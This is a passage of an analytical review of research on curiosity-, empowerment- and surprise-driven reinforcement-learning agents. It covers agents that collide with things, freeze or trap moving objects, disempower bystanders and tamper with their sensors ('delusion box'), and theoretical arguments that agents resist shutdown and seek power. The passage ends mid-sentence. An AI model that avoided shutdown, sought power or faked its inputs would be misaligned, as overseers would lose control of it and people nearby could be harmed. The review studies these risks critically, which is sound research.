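In *Implementation of Strangely Behaving Intelligent Agents to Determine Human Intervention* (2023, in the 2022 volume of the *Journal on Artificial Intelligence*), Rosser, Walters and colleagues set out to produce bad behaviour. They used the Unity game engine's curiosity module in three walled environments. In PushBlock, the agent pushes a block to a target. In Hallway, it goes to the goal that matches a block's colour. In Pyramids, it presses a switch, knocks over a pyramid and reaches the brick that falls from the top.

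The researchers trained agents for 150,000 steps under eight combinations of curiosity strength, reward and penalty in each environment. The strengths ranged from zero or nearly zero to 10, well above the recommended maximum, which the researchers put at 0.1. They then watched the trained agents for periods of 60, 180 and 300 seconds and counted the goals they reached and their collisions with other objects. They combined the counts into a ratio,

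goals / (goals + collisions + 0.001).

The networks used for comparison came already trained with Unity's toolkit. They reached 78.6 goals with 4.1 collisions in PushBlock, 52 goals with 2.6 collisions in Hallway, and 10.4 goals with 14.6 collisions in Pyramids. For the first experiment, the paper gives numbers only for the combinations with the most collisions.

| Environment | Curiosity strength | Task reward | Goals | Collisions |
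|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushBlock | Off | 50 | 14.3 | 8.7 |
| PushBlock | 0.1 | 0.5 | 45 | 34.3 |
| Hallway | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 166 |
| Hallway | 1 | 1 | 0 | 439 |
| Hallway | 10 | 1 | 0 | 611 |
| Pyramids | 10 | 2 | 0 | 372 |
| Pyramids | 10 | 200 | 0.3 | 283 |

The misbehaviour was bumping into things and failing to reach goals. The researchers also described the agents in Hallway as timid or hesitant and those in Pyramids as reckless. These are impressions from watching the agents, and the researchers don't explain how they formed them.

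Some evidence suggests that curiosity contributed. In Pyramids, both combinations on the list had the highest curiosity strength. In Hallway, with a small reward and a large penalty, collisions rose from 439 to 611 when curiosity strength increased from 1 to 10. But with a large reward and a small penalty, the Hallway agent with a curiosity strength of 0.1 is on the list, while those with strengths of 1 and 10 are not. One of the two PushBlock agents on the list had no curiosity.

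A bigger problem is that the networks from the toolkit are a poor baseline. A fair baseline would be trained with the same rewards and penalties for the same 150,000 steps, but with curiosity switched off. An agent that reaches no goals may have learned very little.

The second half of the study fits this explanation. The researchers trained agents again, for about 10 million steps in PushBlock, and tried several ways to reduce collisions. An agent without any of these remedies reached 46 goals with 6 collisions. The table reporting this result has the same case number as the Hallway agent that had 166 collisions. The researchers had also changed the agents' sensors and rewards, so longer training may not fully explain the difference.

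Some of the remedies worked well. In Hallway, one version penalised collisions, ended the episode after a collision and made the size of the reward depend on a training statistic. Its agents averaged 48 goals and 0.4 collisions. In Pyramids, the remedies reduced collisions from 17.6 to 10 or fewer, but goals also fell from 8.6 to 0.4, so the drop in collisions is weak evidence of safety.

Rosser and colleagues warn that exploring agents could threaten people and their surroundings in the real world. Their experiments show that a badly balanced reward can quickly produce an agent that keeps running into things, which would matter for a robot. They don't show that curiosity at ordinary strengths has this effect, or that an agent becomes dangerous after learning its task well. The experiments also count brushing against a wall the same as a hard crash.

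### Looking for faults in games

Game companies want agents to find faults before players do, so their tests come closer to measuring how novelty rewards affect the discovery of glitches. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues built a map 500 metres on each side, with climbable walls, elevators and difficult jumps, for *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). They deliberately added some faults, including a missing piece of solid wall and surfaces that froze the player in place.

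They trained 320 agents at once on novelty alone. All the agents shared a record of visited positions at least 5 metres apart, and the reward for a position was

r = 0.5 × (1 − N/500),

where N is the number of visits so far by all the agents. The reward falls to zero after 500 visits. Since every step counts as a visit and a minute of play has 3,000 steps, a single agent standing still would use up a position in ten seconds. Like the later *Pokémon Red* agents, these agents earned nothing for animated scenery, because the reward depends on position.

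The best version, which also received camera input from the game, explored 90% of the map in about 24 hours. Agents that acted at random restarted from previously visited positions in the same way, but reached only the easily accessible areas. Each method had five runs, so this is good evidence that the novelty-trained policy improved coverage.

The trained agents found all the planted places where a player could get stuck and left the map through the missing piece of wall. They also found faults that nobody had planted. An incorrect slope at one corner let them climb a wall that should have required an elevator. They also got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky.

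That last fault earned no game score, so a task reward can't explain it. It could have earned a novelty bonus, because positions in mid-air also counted as new. But the agents may have fallen into the gap by accident while exploring, and the paper doesn't report whether they learned to go back. The coverage results suggest that random agents would have missed faults in hard-to-reach areas, but the paper doesn't report how many faults those agents found, so we can't calculate how much the bonus increased the rate of discovery.

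A newer study, *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, does have such a count, although its reward isn't intrinsic. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. In 20 runs with an ordinary task reward, the agents found only two ways of scoring.

The researchers then trained agents one after another and gave each no reward for repeating an earlier agent's strategy. A shot counted as a repeat if it was of the same type and within 2 metres of the earlier agent's average position. In two series of runs, the first ten agents found the original two strategies and eight more. Six of the strategies from the first trial matched exploits that human testers had already found. Training the ten agents in one series took 14 hours.

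Refusing to reward repeats increased the number of strategies found from two to ten, with half as many agents. This worked because the agents still earned their reward by scoring goals, and the rule excluded only strategies already found. The result supports the idea that a task reward and pressure for variety work well together for finding exploits. It doesn't show that the agents sought exploits as such, and people still had to judge which strategies were exploits and which were just good hockey.

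*Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) found that a team of curious agents covered more of a 3D game than a single learning agent, and did so faster. Because the number of agents changed, this comparison shows the benefit of teamwork rather than of curiosity.

### Permanent damage, resets and new environments

None of these studies measured whether agents caused changes that they or anyone else couldn't undo. A wall in Unity is undamaged after 600 collisions, and the hide-and-seek comparison of exploration bonuses recorded only how far agents and boxes moved. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) comes somewhat closer. It compares intrinsic motivations in grid worlds that can contain fatal danger, and finds that this danger affects how well each motivation works for exploration. But death harms the agent, and a study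 of disruption would also have to count permanent changes to the environment.

The studies didn't test whether agents resist being reset, either. The closest behaviour is the procrastination in DoorKey, where reaching the goal ends the episode and agents with an uncorrected bonus took longer to reach it. They were collecting bonuses on the way, and the puzzle gave them no way to interfere with the reset. A proper test would include something like a switch that disables the reset and compare how often agents with and without the bonus use it.

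The studies also did not test whether disruptive behaviour carries over to a new kind of environment. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used random maps, but of the same puzzles the agents had trained on. Rosser and colleagues mention the danger of a learned strategy in new environments but do not report testing this. Fuchs and colleagues note that slight changes in the goalie's behaviour can easily throw off a trained policy, which is a reason to doubt that specific exploits would carry over. However, those agents were trained to score goals, and a general tendency to disrupt the environment could persist even if a particular exploit stopped working.

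## Agents rewarded for control or for predictability

In the cases so far, agents were rewarded for novelty, surprise or performing a task, and influenced their environment as a by-product. Some researchers have instead rewarded agents for influence itself, or for keeping their surroundings predictable. Control is the goal for these agents, whereas general arguments that most goals favour control treat it as a means. The agents tunnelled through earth, froze moving objects and shot monsters. In some environments, they interfered much more than novelty-seeking agents did.

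### Empowerment in a small grid

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could influence what it later observes. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it using mutual information, the number of bits that a sequence of actions A reveals about a later observation S:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation before we know the actions, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. The result depends on how often the agent chooses each sequence, so empowerment is the largest value that any set of probabilities p(a) can give:

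E = max I(S; A), over all p(a).

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has only one outcome, so H(S|A) is zero. H(S) is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes.

Suppose a wall separates two rooms of 3 × 3 cells, and the agent stands next to the middle of the wall. At each step, it can move in one of four directions or stay put, and it observes only its own position. In two steps it can reach 7 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If it removes the piece of wall next to it, it can also reach 4 cells in the other room, which raises its empowerment to log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. If it were walled into a single cell, its empowerment would be log₂ 1, or zero.

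The same calculation for five steps in a 10 × 10 maze gives between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, depending on where the agent starts. These values correspond to 11 and 46 reachable cells.

Empowerment and prediction error rank two kinds of television remote control in opposite ways. If the remote has one button that picks one of 30 channels at random, the agent controls little more than whether the picture changes, and its empowerment is about 0.9 bits. With 30 buttons, one per channel, its empowerment is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Prediction-error curiosity keeps rewarding the agent only for using the random button. Empowerment doesn't fade with familiarity, because it depends on what the agent could do next and not on what it has already seen.

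Empowerment also rewards an agent for options it never uses, so an agent maximising empowerment may work hard to make something possible and then not do it.

### Stairs, tunnels and lava

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) tested such an agent in a block world inspired by *Minecraft*. The agent could move in four directions, pick up or place a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It could carry one block at a time. The agent fell if nothing was beneath it, but earth blocks did not.

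The agent, which had no training, tried to maximise its empowerment over 15 steps. Every turn, it used an exact model of the world, supplied by the researchers, to work out the state that each of its 12 actions would lead to. About 15 quadrillion 15-step sequences were possible from each state, so the agent simulated 1,000 random ones and counted the different places where they ended. It then took the action with the highest count.

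The first experiments tried three kinds of body in a world 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, with earth in the bottom five layers. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. An agent that could fly, for which earth was only an obstacle, dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, but often left the corners standing.

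An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was. If it dug down, it couldn't get back up, so it would have fewer places within reach. The places it could dig to counted toward its empowerment even if it never dug, so it benefited from leaving the ground intact and keeping that option. A reward for control can evidently favour leaving things alone when the agent couldn't undo a change.

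In an earlier short paper, *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge and Polani (2013) compared two climbing agents with the same 12 actions, one driven by empowerment and the other choosing at random. After about 100 turns, the empowerment agent had built something like a staircase, while the random agent had left the earth nearly unchanged. This is a single illustrated comparison, but the difference is large. In a world packed with earth, the empowerment agent dug tunnels instead.

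Salge and colleagues then added lava, which killed the agent if it came within one block. A dead agent cannot move, so every sequence of actions ends in the same place and its empowerment is zero. The agent therefore avoided death without a separate penalty for dying. Its preference for survival follows from the formula for empowerment, whereas that of the curious Atari agents depended on what the game showed after a death.

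In one world, a stream of lava separated the agent from the larger part of the land. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. It did this without planning the whole sequence. It compared states only one action ahead, and picking up the block and placing it each increased the number of places it could reach.

In another world, the lava spread every five turns. The agent most often built a small island and stood on it. Sometimes it sealed itself underground and dug tunnels, and sometimes it stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. It survived every one of about 50 trials. Its strategy depended on the random sampling of sequences and on what it had built before the lava came close.

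Of the agents discussed so far, these can perhaps most plausibly be said to have a drive for control. The same rule led to different structures in different worlds and bodies, but it consistently increased or protected the agent's freedom to move. However, the researchers built that aim into the rule for choosing actions, and the agent had a perfect model of a tiny world. The result shows what maximising empowerment can do, but it is no reason to expect a novelty bonus to produce the same disposition.

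The result also depends on the researchers' choice to count only the agent's final position as an outcome. Blocks therefore affected empowerment only by changing where the agent could go. If the researchers had also counted the arrangement of the blocks, the agent could have gained empowerment from being able to rearrange them, even where this didn't help it move. Salge and colleagues suggest that sensors for nearby blocks could create incentives to build other kinds of structures.

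### A reward for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for avoiding surprise. The reward is

r = log p(s),

where p is a model of the states that the agent has seen so far in the episode. A familiar state has a high probability and earns more than an unusual one.

The board in this version of *Tetris* had 40 cells, and each piece filled three. The model recorded how often each cell had been full. If every cell has been full 10% of the time, an empty board earns a reward of 40 × log 0.9, or −4.2, while a half-full board earns 20 × log 0.9 + 20 × log 0.1, or −48.2. New pieces keep arriving, so the agent has to clear rows to keep the board mostly empty, as it has usually been.

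The trained agent played almost perfectly and stopped dying. It did as well as an agent trained directly on a penalty for dying. Agents rewarded for prediction error or distillation error made more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their play got worse as training went on.

In two scenarios based on the game *Doom*, enemies threw fireballs at the player. The surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge them, while the novelty-seeking agents again got worse with training. When a simulated humanoid had to keep its balance on a cliff or a pedestal, the surprise-minimising agent learned to stay on, and the novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off, which produced more varied falls.

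These comparisons use the same tasks and average over 6 runs for the games and 12 for the humanoid, so they are good evidence that the two kinds of reward lead to different behaviour. In *Tetris*, the novelty-seeking agents filled the board with odd patterns, which may count as disruption. The researchers also noticed that distillation agents tended to make some Atari games flash a lot, though they did not count the flashes.

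A reward for order was not enough to keep the surprise-minimising agents alive. In early *Doom* experiments, they ended the game as soon as possible to return to a familiar starting state. In *Tetris*, they quickly stacked pieces in a single tower and lost. Berseth and colleagues had to turn on "god mode" in *Doom* and make *Tetris* continue the same episode after a loss, without clearing the record of past states.

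The *Tetris* result also follows from the sign of the reward. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the agent loses less reward in a shorter game. Curious agents instead get a bonus for surviving when the end-of-episode signal is on.

### When avoiding surprise means interfering more

A novelty-seeking agent in a changing world can find novelty just by watching, as the *Pokémon Red* agent did near the water and flowers. A surprise-minimising agent in the same place has to stop the changes or get away from them. In a world where nothing happens by itself, the surprise-minimiser can stand still, but the novelty-seeker has to act to find anything new.

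Berseth and colleagues measured this difference by estimating the entropy of the states each agent visited. Higher entropy means more varied states. The estimates come from three runs per game and are comparable only within a row. They can be negative because some measurements are continuous.

| Game | Random play | Distillation bonus | Surprise-minimising reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tetris* | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
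| *Doom*, defending a line | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| *Carnival* (Atari) | 130.8 | 151.2 | 107.7 |
| *Berzerk* (Atari) | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |

In *Tetris* and *Doom*, the distillation agent saw about as much variety as random play, while the surprise-minimising agent saw far less. In *Berzerk*, the distillation agent differed more from random play. In *Carnival*, both agents changed what they saw by similar amounts, in opposite directions.

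Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built two small worlds to contrast an agent that minimises surprise with one that maximises it. In the first, butterflies moved at random. The surprise-minimising agent caught them, which stopped them from forming new arrangements, while the surprise-maximising agent avoided catching them. In the second, an unchanging maze, the surprise-minimising agent stood still, while the surprise-maximising agent explored until it reached the goal.

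Hugessen and colleagues measure an agent's control over entropy as

f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random),

where H is the entropy of the states that an agent visits. Applied to the *Tetris* figures above, this gives 0.70 for the surprise-minimising agent and 0.09 for the distillation agent. They use f to let a third agent switch between seeking and avoiding surprise. In both worlds, that agent learned to imitate whichever of the other two had the larger effect.

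However, this measure concerns what the agent experiences, which it can change without changing much else. An agent can reduce surprise as effectively by walking into an empty room as by catching every butterfly.

### Freezing whatever moves

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, called this the "dark room" problem and tried to design a reward that avoids it. Their agents saw only part of their surroundings but learned a model that tracked objects out of view. The reward depended on the agent's beliefs about the whole scene, so the agent couldn't exclude a moving object from the reward by looking away.

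The researchers compared several rewards based on these beliefs. An information-gain reward pays the agent when an observation tells it something that it couldn't predict. A certainty reward pays it for knowing the current state. A "niche creation" reward pays it when its current belief resembles its beliefs earlier in the episode. Their main reward, IC2, adds a bonus for uncertainty to niche creation, in order to encourage exploration:

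r = −KL(q ‖ q̄) = Σ q(z) (log q̄(z) − log q(z)).

Here q is the agent's current belief about the state z, and q̄ is the average of its beliefs over the episode. KL measures how much the two differ.

A simple case shows what each reward favours. Suppose a particle jumps at random among four cells, and the agent can ignore it, watch it or freeze it permanently. The table gives the long-run reward per step.

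| Reward | Doesn't know where the particle is | Watches it move | Has frozen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Certainty | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for information gain does best by keeping a particle moving and watching it. An agent rewarded for certainty does equally well by watching or freezing one particle. With several particles, freezing is better because it's hard to watch them all at once. An agent rewarded for niche creation does better by freezing than by watching. In this example, IC2 also rewards total ignorance as much as freezing, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will look for the particle.

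One environment in the experiments had an empty room and a busy room with moving particles, which the agent could stop with a "tag" action. Another had a bouncing box that the agent could freeze or trap, and the third was a *Doom* arena with approaching monsters and a gun. Without any task reward, agents rewarded with IC2, or with niche creation plus information gain, sought out and stopped the moving objects and shot the monsters. In several environments, their control came close to that of policies with access to hidden information.

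The information-gain agents mostly sought out the moving objects and watched them without interfering. In *Doom*, they turned until a monster was close, then kept it in the middle of the view. Agents that minimised surprise in their raw observations, as in Berseth and colleagues' method, tended to hide. Each method had three training runs and 150 test episodes, and the researchers also tested a random policy.

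An agent rewarded for an estimate of its own empowerment did not control the objects either. In two of the environments, it only kept them in view somewhat more often than the random agent. This may be because the reward was hard to estimate from partial views. A reward for potential influence also doesn't necessarily favour using that influence, since permanently freezing a particle removes the option of freezing it later.

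These results are the clearest case in this literature of agents subduing things because of an intrinsic reward, which here was for stability. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that such agents might learn to trap or destroy living things, or disable other robots, unless cooperation were a better way to avoid uncertainty. That is a reasonable inference from the reward. Their environments are weaker evidence of how likely it is, because the researchers chose ones with objects the agent could affect and, in two of the three, included an action for stopping them.

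### Several agents in one world

A change that empowers one agent can leave another worse off. In the block world, the climbing agent built staircases and the flying agent cleared space, and each agent's changes suited it better than they suited the other. Salge and Polani point out that an agent's work would benefit a second agent with a similar body, and they hoped that groups of such agents might build things that help them all.

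More recent simulations suggest that this depends on the agents' relative strength. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) had agents maximise their own empowerment while treating the others' actions as noise. The agents received no reward for dominating or opposing each other. Two agents linked by a tendon cooperated when their strengths were similar, but one came to dominate the other when their strengths were unequal. A flock of 125 agents that would otherwise have settled on one direction split into two bands heading in opposite directions.

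### Helping a user at a bystander's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025, since revised) studies an assistant rewarded for increasing a user's empowerment. This reward is attractive because the assistant doesn't need to know what the user wants, only to keep the user's options open. But a bystander may share the space, and the reward doesn't count the bystander's options.

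The experiments used 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each followed a planned path to a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The assistant learned with PPO and could clear or block paths by moving boxes.

The measure is a simpler relative of empowerment. It uses the mutual information under a fixed way of choosing actions, without looking for the largest possible value. In practice, the researchers estimated how much an agent's first action affected its position three steps later, with all other moves chosen at random. They added up these values over an episode, with later values discounted, to get a total J. The disempowerment of the bystander is then

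D = J(bystander, with the reference assistant) − J(bystander, with the trained assistant).

The reference assistant chose its actions uniformly at random, and a positive D counts as disempowerment.

An assistant's disempowerment score depends on which assistant it is compared with. Suppose a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the bystander's empowerment adds up to 2 over the episode if the box stays there. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, which raises the total to 10. Compared with the random assistant, a trained assistant that never touches the box has a disempowerment of 8. Its score would be 0 if the reference were an assistant that did nothing. Yang and colleagues found a case like this and describe it as disempowerment by omission.

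The researchers tested four levels of ability, each on 100 random layouts. They also trained a second kind of assistant, which inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the user's inferred goal |
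|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's headline range of 27 to 96 percent covers both kinds of assistant. In this experiment, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 percent of layouts. The 96 percent comes from assistants that pursued the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time.

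Most of the other percentages are hard to interpret because the definition counts any reduction, however small. If training made no difference to the bystander, noise in the estimates alone could produce a reduction in about half the layouts. Rates of 43 to 61 percent are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, while 27 and 31 percent suggest the bystander often did better than with a random assistant. The layouts also aren't a sample of ordinary situations, because the program that generated them placed boxes around the user at the start.

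The 96 percent is much too high to be noise. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to stop the interference. This resembles the behaviour of the agents that froze particles to make their world predictable. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, since its reward was calculated on the assumption that the bystander would move at random.

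Giving an assistant more ability sometimes reduced harm. Among empowerment-maximising assistants, the rate of harm fell from 56 to 31 percent when the assistant had no body and could move any box. The researchers think this assistant had more ways to help the user and was less likely to harm the bystander by accident. Without a body, it also couldn't physically block anyone. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode.

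The further drop to 27 percent is too small to mean much, and it may be partly due to the reference, a random assistant. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet.

The two kinds of assistant had statistically similar rates of disempowerment when they had a body, but the choice of reward made a large difference on the same layouts when they didn't. This supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion that disempowerment depends on the assistant's learned behavior as well as the layout.

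Layout also matters. In a separate set of 110 layouts, where an agent had to fetch a key before its goal counted, the empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. The researchers retrained the assistant on those 106 to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. This method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowded place.

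## The argument from novelty-seeking to disruption and control

The agents that froze particles or dug tunnels did so because their designers had rewarded stability or influence. A more general argument holds that an agent rewarded only for novelty would also come to disrupt and control its surroundings, as a means of finding more novelty. It has four premises:

1. Familiar surroundings stop producing reward.
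2. Changing the surroundings produces reward again.
3. To keep making changes, the agent has to stay switched on and keep its options open.
4. After training, the agent takes these tendencies into new settings.

Each premise has something going for it. The trouble is that the support for one sometimes counts against another.

### Familiar surroundings stop producing reward

Most of the bonuses described so far shrink as an agent repeats itself, and there is a general reason to expect this. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes two ideal agents, BayesExp and Inq, that explore to gain information, measured by how much their beliefs about the world would change. If such an agent starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn. For example, an agent that could be in any of 1,024 equally likely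 worlds lacks 10 bits of information, and once it has them, it has nothing left to learn about its world.

That includes the things it could break, so disruption eventually stops producing reward too.

For agents with cruder bonuses, the premise can be false. The *Pokémon Red* agent stayed in its first town because the water, flowers and passers-by kept producing reward. Even when an agent's reward is low because it has little left to learn, it will disrupt its surroundings only if disruption brings more reward than its other options.

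### Changing the surroundings produces reward again

An agent can learn some things only by intervening. It could watch a closed box for a year without finding out whether the box floats. The wall-firing agents and the robot arm that threw blocks also show that real bonuses can favour actions that change something.

But an agent can usually find novelty in other ways, such as going somewhere new or watching something that changes by itself. Breaking things can also use up a source of novelty. In the butterfly world that Hugessen and colleagues built, the surprise-maximising agent avoided catching butterflies because free butterflies kept forming new arrangements. The premise therefore holds only where changing things yields more novelty than travelling or watching, and doesn't remove too much later novelty.

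There is another alternative, which is to leave the world alone and change what the sensors report.

### Tampering with the inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which ideal agents would use a "delusion box", a hypothetical device between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with one of its choosing.

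An agent that maximises reward will use the box, because its reward arrives as part of its observations and the box can set it to the maximum of 1. If r̄ is the average reward the agent expects without the box, it starts using the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds

1 / (2 − r̄).

With r̄ = 0.5, the probability is about 0.67. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations will use the box to fake those observations if this is quicker than reaching the goal. An agent rewarded for correct predictions will make the box show something predictable.

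The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Its utility is −ρ, where ρ is the total prior probability of the worlds that still fit its experience. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, 8 of which contain a delusion box. If the agent has learned that its own world is one of those 8, its utility is −0.5. The box shows only what the agent programmed it to show, so using it rules out no more worlds. Three observations of the real world, each eliminating half of the remaining candidates, would raise the utility to −0.0625. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent won't use the box consistently, and that this kind of agent may be best suited to a general artificial intelligence.

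A knowledge-seeker has no reason to settle for an illusion, but that also means it has to keep interacting with the real world, which it could disrupt. Ring and Orseau judge the agent by whether it behaves as designed, not by how it affects the things it investigates.

Their results are also less secure than theorems, and they present them as "statements" supported by "arguments". They model each world as a deterministic program, so a television showing coin flips would look like a rich source of knowledge, with every flip ruling out half the remaining programs. Agents such as Inq, which allow for chance, would learn nothing from a coin they already knew to be fair.

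Real curious agents have done worse than the ideal one. In a driving task in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, agents rewarded for prediction error explored far less once they could replace the car's readings with random numbers. Replacing the readings this way is close to using a delusion box. So agents that seek surprise can tamper with their inputs instead of disrupting their environment.

Besides seeking knowledge, another way to avoid tampering is to define an agent's utility over its model of the world instead of over its raw observations, as Hibbard proposes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. The agent then gains nothing by faking observations, provided its model is accurate. Hibbard grants that an agent with a bad model can fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

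### Staying on and keeping options open

The classic argument for this premise comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" and argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have several of them, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. The same argument applies to a curious agent, because it can't see anything new while it is off.

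This kind of drive comes from reasoning about a goal, not from a reward for self-protection. If the argument works for a curious agent, it also works for the chess robot, so it gives us no reason to expect a curious agent to seek more control than one trained on a score.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

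POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can obtain starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An off state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can move at once to either of two rooms and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three rooms, the power is 3/4.

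The main theorem concerns where an optimal agent ends up. Suppose an agent can go left to the off state or right to a hall with three rooms, and can stay in any of the rooms forever. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the off state and the three rooms. The off state gets the 4 in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. With 1,000 rooms, staying on would be best in 99.9% of the assignments.

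"Most reward functions" in this theorem means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't shuffle rewards. If a designer gives the off state the highest reward, the agent switches itself off. The theorem also assumes a finite world that the agent can fully observe, a fixed reward for each state and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

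A novelty bonus breaks the assumption of a fixed reward, because the reward for visiting a room depends on how often the agent has been there. This affects the result about shutdown. If every room gives a reward of 1/√N on the Nth visit, the average reward over unlimited time approaches zero whatever the agent does, so an agent that maximises that average has no reason to prefer staying on. Turner and colleagues have other results that hold for any discount factor, but these also assume fixed rewards and require symmetries that few environments have.

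An agent that discounts future reward has a reason to stay on, but that reason is only as strong as the novelty it still expects. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying on is worth 100 if the bonus is 1 per step, but only 0.1 if the bonus is 0.001. Some bonuses can become negative. The reachability bonus of Savinov and colleagues falls toward −0.015 per step once an agent's memory is full of nearby places. An agent that had to stay there would get a discounted total of −1.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get if it were switched off.

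Turner and colleagues cite the curious Atari agents as a case where an agent's goal makes avoiding death useful. As the survival arithmetic showed, how useful it is for those agents depends on how dull the start of the next game is. Turner and colleagues' own example, *Pac-Man*, is a better model of permanent shutdown because death leads to a final game-over screen.

Keeping options open can also discourage disruption. Turner and colleagues consider a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Their results suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase right away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Salge and colleagues' empowerment agent left the ground intact for a similar reason when it was unable to climb out of holes. If a curious agent does value its options, we should expect it to be careful with changes it can't undo, which are the most worrying kind.

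The action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal either. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal twice as often.

Ring and Orseau's analysis supports a related conclusion, that an agent trained on ordinary reward has the purest survival drive. They extended their model so that the world could rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the reward-maximising agent became equivalent to an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the delusion box gave it full reward for as long as its program stayed intact. The knowledge-seeking agent also tried to survive, but it still had to explore and learn.

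### When exploration has no limit

Self-preservation also conflicts with thorough exploration. Cohen and colleagues studied "asymptotically optimal" agents, which in any computable world eventually do as well as anyone could from their current position. They proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it no longer gets any real opportunity to destroy itself, like a person in a padded cell. The proof assumes that the true world doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever.

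The proof relies on the fact that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has opened a door ten times and found nothing. In some possible world that matches its experience so far, opening the door an eleventh time leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that never tried again would fail in that world, and the agent can't rule out that it is in that world. The same reasoning applies to every other action and sequence of actions, including dangerous ones. If one of these has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

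Under the theorem, any event either happens or goes out of reach. This applies to the agent's destruction, but also to events such as the agent burning down the building. The theorem is therefore the most direct theoretical argument from exploration to disruption, and it holds even if the agent gains nothing from the fire.

The argument makes a very demanding assumption about the agent, that it explores forever and takes every computable world seriously, however far-fetched. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and deciding not to find out. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs, can likewise decide not to test a possibility.

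Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that can always earn 0.5 per step. A second action pays nothing at first but might begin to pay 1 at some unknown time, or never. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the very start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If it fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever work is down to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most

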